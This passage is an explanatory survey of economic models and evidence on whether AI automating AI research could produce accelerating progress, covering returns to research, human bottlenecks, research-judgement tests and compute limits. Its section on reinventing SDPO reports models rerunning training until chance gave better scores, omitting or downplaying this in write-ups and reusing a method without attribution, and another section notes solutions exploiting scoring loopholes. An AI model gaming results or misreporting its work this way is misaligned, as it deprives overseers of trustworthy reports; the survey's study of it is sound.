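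- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same team can achieve. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder at all.

As long as β is above zero, human research can keep up a steady percentage rate only by adding people. AI could change this, because more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, effort equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

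dA/dt = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = θ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, A is the only thing on the right that changes. As A rises, λ pushes the growth rate up by supplying more researchers, and β pulls it down by making ideas harder to find. The ratio of the two is the returns to research:

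r = λ/β

It determines which of three things happens:

- If r is below 1, progress fades. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This is singular growth.

The ratio also has a practical meaning. If cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. When λ is 1, for example, the equation makes A^β rise in step with the total amount of research done so far. Doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is the same as 2^r. (Notation varies between papers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise has different values.)

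No real quantity will reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks one will. If an equation predicts singular growth, some factor it leaves out must limit growth before the predicted date. The equation could still be a good guide until then, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic that must eventually run out of people to infect.

Ord also shows that progress can accelerate for ever without becoming singular. For example, the second doubling of efficiency might take half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Jones's equation excludes this possibility because it makes growth depend on a fixed power of A, a form that economists chose partly for convenience. The equation also treats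 progress as continuous, but AI improves in cycles, and Ord argues that singular growth requires the length of those cycles to shrink towards zero.

### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, which is about the recent pace by Eth and Davidson's estimate. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as efficient.

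| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months |

At r = 1.2, all the doublings after the tenth would take no more than another 17 months in total, however many there are. At r = 0.8, the eleventh doubling alone would take almost three years.

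The two cases look similar at first. The first three doublings take about 16 months at r = 1.2 and about 22 months at r = 0.8. An outside observer with imprecise measurements, unsure whether the first doubling took exactly six months, could easily fail to tell the cases apart for more than a year.

A lower λ narrows the gap further. If λ is 0.5 and r stays the same, ten doublings take about 47 months at r = 1.2 and 91 months at r = 0.8, instead of 38 and 148. A lower λ means more duplicated work, so adding AI researchers helps less. But if r is unchanged, β must be lower too, so ideas get harder to find more slowly. So r determines whether progress speeds up or fades, and λ affects how sharply.

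An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be very fast at first. When AI can do all the research, a company might suddenly gain the equivalent of a huge number of researchers, which would shorten the first doubling before the feedback loop had any effect. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two. If it fell to one month and r were 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI would become about 30 times as efficient in ten months, even though progress was slowing throughout. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, then 12, then less than eight.

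### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research, because the same equation describes human researchers. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the research input, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied this relationship and more elaborate statistical methods to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns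 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* This is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to rule out a higher value.

For computer vision and three other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined this rate with the number of people publishing on each subject and started from deliberately vague assumptions about r. The central estimates were all above 1, from 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way to find the best plan under constraints) to 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. But each estimate rested on a single data point, and statistically, none was clearly above 1.

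Language models are more relevant to AGI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025, with one-third of the weight on staff and two-thirds on computing power. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending about 3.7-fold and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.96, half the language-model estimate based on papers.

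Eth and Davidson's own range depends more on judgement. They start from an earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, then allow for gains missing from the data. They think r might rise by up to a factor of two if they count the further gains from better ways of prompting a finished model or connecting it to other software. Counting new abilities, and not only more efficient versions of old ones, might raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments lead them to a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips has stopped growing. The lower range is the relevant one for whether better software alone could sustain an explosion, although people often quote the higher one.

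*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 in its simulations. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is based mainly on the cost of running AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.

| Source | Main evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
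| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models and growth in staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, plus judgement | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |

Only one central estimate in the table is below 1, but the six estimates aren't independent, because several rely on the same computer vision data and their authors overlap. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because the data are best there. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is closer to the kind of AI that might automate research. Both choices are defensible, and they put r on opposite sides of 1. The evidence makes an r of 0.3, as in the wider economy, look unlikely for AI software, but it is too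 weak to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2.

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Both growth rates in the ratio are high and uncertain, so a modest error in either can move r across the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress it collects range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole model-building process. If effort still triples, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest 2.1. This range is wider than that of the central estimates in the table, even though only the numerator varies.

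Research effort is just as hard to measure. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, commonly use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work in computer vision. A count of papers on language would leave out that work, and a count of staff at AI companies would leave out university research. Companies have probably expanded faster than universities, so including academic work would make total effort appear to grow more slowly and would raise the estimate of r. Spending figures can also make r look too low, because real effort grows more slowly than spending when salaries rise or new recruits are less productive than existing staff.

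Erdil and colleagues report a more basic difficulty. A good measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than an equation in which effort has no effect, but in many practical cases no available measure does. Effort and progress both rise smoothly over time, so we can't tell from their trends how much one caused the other.

The most serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that computing power grew throughout the period they cover. Researchers had more chips for experiments each year, and some of the progress credited to people may have come from the chips. Bigger computers also made new easy discoveries possible, because methods that were useless on small models began to work on large ones. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not explore larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms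 help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, even a huge leap in algorithms would leave AI's abilities almost unchanged until more chips arrived.

This objection can be overstated. Developers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they knew larger computers were coming and had little reason to look for anything else. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at its existing scale. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments each year. The AI industry has never gone for long without more computing power, so there is no historical evidence of how these effects would balance. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing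 what they discover.

The efficiency measures also have problems. The feedback loop in the equation depends on how little compute AI needs to run, since that determines the number of AI researchers. But the computer vision figures measure how little compute AI needs for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how little experience it needs. These may improve at different rates. More importantly, the equation treats doubling an AI's efficiency as doubling the number of researchers, and doesn't separately account for making each one more intelligent. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research today. If greater intelligence is worth far more than greater numbers, the actual feedback is stronger than r suggests. But intelligence has probably also grown more slowly than efficiency, so using it to measure progress could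 lower r. Nobody has a good way to convert gains in intelligence into equivalent gains in efficiency.

Even an accurate estimate of r for the past might not apply later, because r can change. It must eventually fall to zero, since research can't improve on the most efficient method possible. Eth and Davidson infer that AI is more likely to set off an explosion if it takes over AI research early, while more easy improvements remain. On this view, AI that automates research in 2027 would find more of them than AI that does so in 2040. The difference could be small if the limit on efficiency is very far away, and they see no reason to think it is only just above human ability.

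Another problem is that Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that a company with enough AI researchers could make a decade of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A constant λ might work well for a team that grows from 100 to 200 and poorly for one that grows to ten million.

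The steady conditions behind the estimates already show signs of ending. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort in the equation should include that work, but most of the estimates rely on data from when people did nearly all the work. Replacing L with C × A also assumes that AI has taken over every part of research. Tadepalli drops that assumption, and in his model acceleration sustains itself only if a second condition is met, that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

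## The parts of AI research that still need people

As long as people do some part of AI research, that part can limit how much AI speeds up the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing code and running trials and 10 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If people still make those decisions, the project will take at least 10 days even if AI does the rest instantly, a tenfold speed-up. If AI does the coding and trials ten times as fast as people, the project will take 19 days, a speed-up of about five times.

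This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 pointed out that extra processors help little when some steps of a program have to run one after another. As a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it does that share. If p is one half, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace.

Economists call a similar problem the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far less labour to make the same goods, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If AI makes code and analysis almost free, the work that still needs people will likewise make up most of the cost of each discovery.

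### How high the ceiling is

A company can partly get around the limit. Staff who no longer write code can move to the work AI can't do, so if AI takes over 90% of tasks, each remaining task can have ten times as many people. The company can also change the mix of work, for example by running many more trials and thinking less about each one. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, nothing can replace the scarcer input, so that input limits how fast research can go.

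Call the share of tasks AI can do α and the elasticity σ. If σ is below 1 and AI labour is free and unlimited, the most research a company can produce, as a multiple of what its staff would produce without AI, is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
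| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

Automation of 90% can therefore mean a tenfold gain or one of several hundredfold. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of the whole economy and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling on the gain from 90% automation would be about 760,000-fold, which is too large to be of much practical use.

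Real companies would also fall well short of the ceiling, because they don't have unlimited AI labour. With σ at 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff would raise output about 68-fold, and 1,000 times the staff would raise it about 210-fold.

The formula also makes the last tasks far more valuable to automate than the first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point about the world economy. With σ at 0.61, automating the first 10% of tasks raises the ceiling by about 31%, while going from 89% to 99% raises it about 470-fold. Steady progress in automation could therefore have little visible effect for years before having a very large one. This ceiling disappears once AI can do every task.

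### Tadepalli's two conditions

Jones's equation lets many weak researchers substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli, at the AI policy institute GovAI, built a model that partly avoids this problem.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and gives the company a fixed staff and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI. Better AI then helps in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks for each unit of computing power. As the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The symbols λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation, namely how much extra research effort helps and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are true:

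- Efficiency returns: λη/β is above 1.
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β) is above 1.

If AI's efficiency improves quickly but its capability doesn't, AI does an enormous amount of cheap work on some tasks while people struggle to keep up with the rest. Progress then slows to the speed of the human tasks, which is another example of the Baumol effect.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the number of AI researchers limits progress. A company whose chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers can still run only 1,000 after AI learns new tasks. Those researchers spread over more of the work, but their total effort stays the same while ideas get harder to find. In this model, efficiency gains play the role that population growth plays in ordinary economies.

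To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, but these ratings are judgements about one moment. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, in four steps:

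1. Measure each task by how long it takes a human expert.
2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Weight tasks by the hours they take, so that a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Assume that beyond four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail.

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work still left to people. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the working hours in this set. On the fitted curve, an AI with a four-hour horizon would leave that 74% to people, one with an eight-hour horizon about 30%, and one with a 16-hour horizon about 12%.

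Taken literally, this means that Claude Mythos Preview could already do almost nine-tenths of AI research in April 2026. That is probably far too high, since real research is much less tidy than METR's tasks. Tadepalli uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks, not its level. But that rate will also be wrong if AI takes over long, vague projects more slowly than tidy tasks of the same length.

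### The estimates and the 49%

Tadepalli compares both kinds of progress with the growth of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07. Time horizons doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. At that rate, software alone would cut the human-only share to less than a third of its size each year, and capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of the total research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raise the ceiling set by human tasks 11-fold. Both figures need to be above two for progress to accelerate.

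On these numbers, tasks that need people are less of an obstacle than the diminishing returns to efficiency. But the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, producing self-sustaining acceleration. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research.

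The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate is large but uncertain. Only 15 of the timed tasks took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the curve for longer work is based on very little data. Fitting the curve only from one hour upwards gives a k of 0.52 instead of 1.31. Either this change or setting σ to zero would lower capability returns to about 1.4. Making both changes would lower them to about 0.5, and people would hold progress back after all.

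Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use and the possibility that AI takes over all of research. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

### Tests of research judgement

Research judgement includes research taste, the ability to decide what evidence would answer a question, and the ability to notice when an approach has failed. Most tests of AI leave out judgement because they need a result that a computer can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the main questions of two good papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results as submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

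One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular-data model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. It could also ask other AI tools to review its drafts.

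The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' first attempts. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for safer, less interesting claims. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

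AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review step never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use its judgements to train it to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues can't confirm this, because two bad papers don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

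A repeat of the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding software, gave similar results. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding real data that suited the problem, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had little money to test its best idea properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These weaknesses probably matter little for the verdict, since the papers' flaws were plain enough for other AI systems to find. A more serious problem, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most of it comes from steady improvement on measurable goals, agents whose papers NeurIPS would reject could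 still speed it up a lot.

### Reinventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that was closer to the companies' daily work. AI had to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

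GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and most of the advantage vanished when Epoch AI compared results after equal time. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. People would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

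GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished testing. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the test mostly measured how well they could carry out a known idea. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

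This test covers one invention in one area, and the standard is high because a published method is one of the ideas that worked. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably not have found it either. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, which may have lowered its score.

Larger collections of AI-produced research also suggest that AI does competent work more reliably than it produces new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which 936 agents each produced a study over 12 weeks. In blind comparisons, their studies scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined about 250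 solutions to AI research tasks. Reviewers found three with a novel approach and 16 that exploited loopholes in the scoring. The three did not come from the models with the best overall scores, so better performance on such tasks may not bring more originality.

The newest models also fall short on ordinary research work. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

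### Will friction slow the loop?

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert offers an explanation of why such gaps might persist. He accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but argues that an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

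Lambert's main example is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a single error score by trying thousands of small changes, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert writes that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand intelligence better.

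Friction alone doesn't make progress linear. If every round of improvement lost the same fraction of its gains, an accelerating process would be slower but would still accelerate. For progress to fade, losses must grow as AI gets better. Lambert expects this because he thinks adding more agents leads to more repetition. In Jones's equation that would mean a low λ, but whether it is low enough is an open question. So far the evidence from 2026 does not favour linear progress, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed.

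The usual reply to Lambert is that AI keeps acquiring abilities that people thought were out of reach. Jack Clark (2026), who has a stake in the conclusion as a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this case from public benchmarks in *Import AI 455*. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that, by his figures, the success rate on one test of fixing real software faults rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Another test asked models to speed up the training of a small language model. Their average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Clark puts the chance that AI will train a stronger successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%.

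Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous engineering of this sort. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly assumes that much of the work amounts to writing software. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* goes further and says there is no reason to expect AI research to be an exception to the pattern of more computing power beating human ingenuity.

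There is some evidence for this reply. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents overcame all but one of the technical obstacles. But a computer can check the results of nearly all the abilities on Clark's list, and rising scores on those are weak evidence that AI is getting better at choosing good questions. Clark concedes, in answer to a reader of Import AI, that there is little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a field.

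Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tuned the training of a small model by hand for months, then left an agent to work on it overnight. The agent found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Karpathy concluded that researchers should get out of the way wherever results are easy to measure, but he finds AI worse at anything "softer". In a similar contest without internet access, Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than other models at cutting the number of training steps a small model needs. They chose better experiments and read noisy results more carefully, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Some parts of research judgement are therefore improving before AI can supply original ideas.

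AI might also compensate for weak judgement by trying far more ideas than people could. This works best when each trial takes little computing power and has a clear score, as in Karpathy's case. It would have helped less with the two rejected papers, because reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data rather than the number of experiments. Where this approach works, the company needs less human judgement for each discovery but more computing power for experiments.

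## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold AI researchers back

Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test research ideas, as distinct from training the final model or running it. Automated researchers could make it very scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of these experts. Such companies now employ thousands. If a million automated researchers had 100,000 chips for experiments, ten would share each chip, and most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Automated researchers also run on chips, so adding more researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

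AI researchers couldn't skip experiments, because theory rarely shows whether a change to a neural network will help. Small experiments can also be misleading. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little, but it became important once models grew.

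### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About 10% of this paid for the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and unreleased models. These figures are rough because they rely on press reports of investor documents and guesses about the size of each final run. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, with final runs accounting for about 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

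Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on computing power for experiments if a little more thought could replace them. But skilled researchers were scarce and expensive in 2024, so companies may have used chips to save researchers' time. If AI labour were almost free, they might use the same chips much more carefully.

The stock of chips is currently growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Economists still study the case where the stock is fixed, because AI labour could multiply far faster than anyone can build data centres.

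### Labour and compute in one equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour and experiment compute in a standard economic formula:

F = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how well labour can replace compute, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how well some research tasks can replace others. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

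Suppose the weights are equal and the company starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1. It then multiplies labour by 1,000 and adds no chips. If σ is 0.5, all the exponents are −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

If σ is 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
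| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | No ceiling |

To find out whether progress could keep accelerating, Whitfill and Wu put F into Jones's equation in place of plain research labour. The answer depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, returns to research (r) must exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, it must be above 3.
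- If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

All published central estimates of r are below 2. On those estimates, even an elasticity of 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a large temporary speed-up.

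### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute for each employee. In their model, a 1% rise in relative wages raises compute per employee by σ%. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

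They first treated raw computing power as the input to research. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour could replace compute very well, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. On this measure, a company whose training runs grow tenfold needs ten times as much research compute to run as many experiments as before. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

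The results differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly, but companies kept paying for them, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

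Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. The frontier-experiment version also has a serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, the very variable whose effect they want to measure. Epoch AI's figures add to the doubt, since they imply that most of what OpenAI counted as training spending did not go to final runs of released models either.

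Even the optimistic estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Researchers can also study the problem by asking whether past improvements in algorithms would have helped much without bigger computers. An influential earlier estimate was that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from.

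Researchers took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the transformer. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

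Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage in efficiency grew with scale, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would make training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data would multiply that gain by 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale would multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain would be about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, about ten of which come from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

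This matters for the estimates of r. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they wouldn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Anyone who used the LSTM comparison would credit researchers with progress that came from using more compute.

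If computing power stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop too. Useful new ideas would also be harder to recognise, since an idea that helps only in large models can look useless in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

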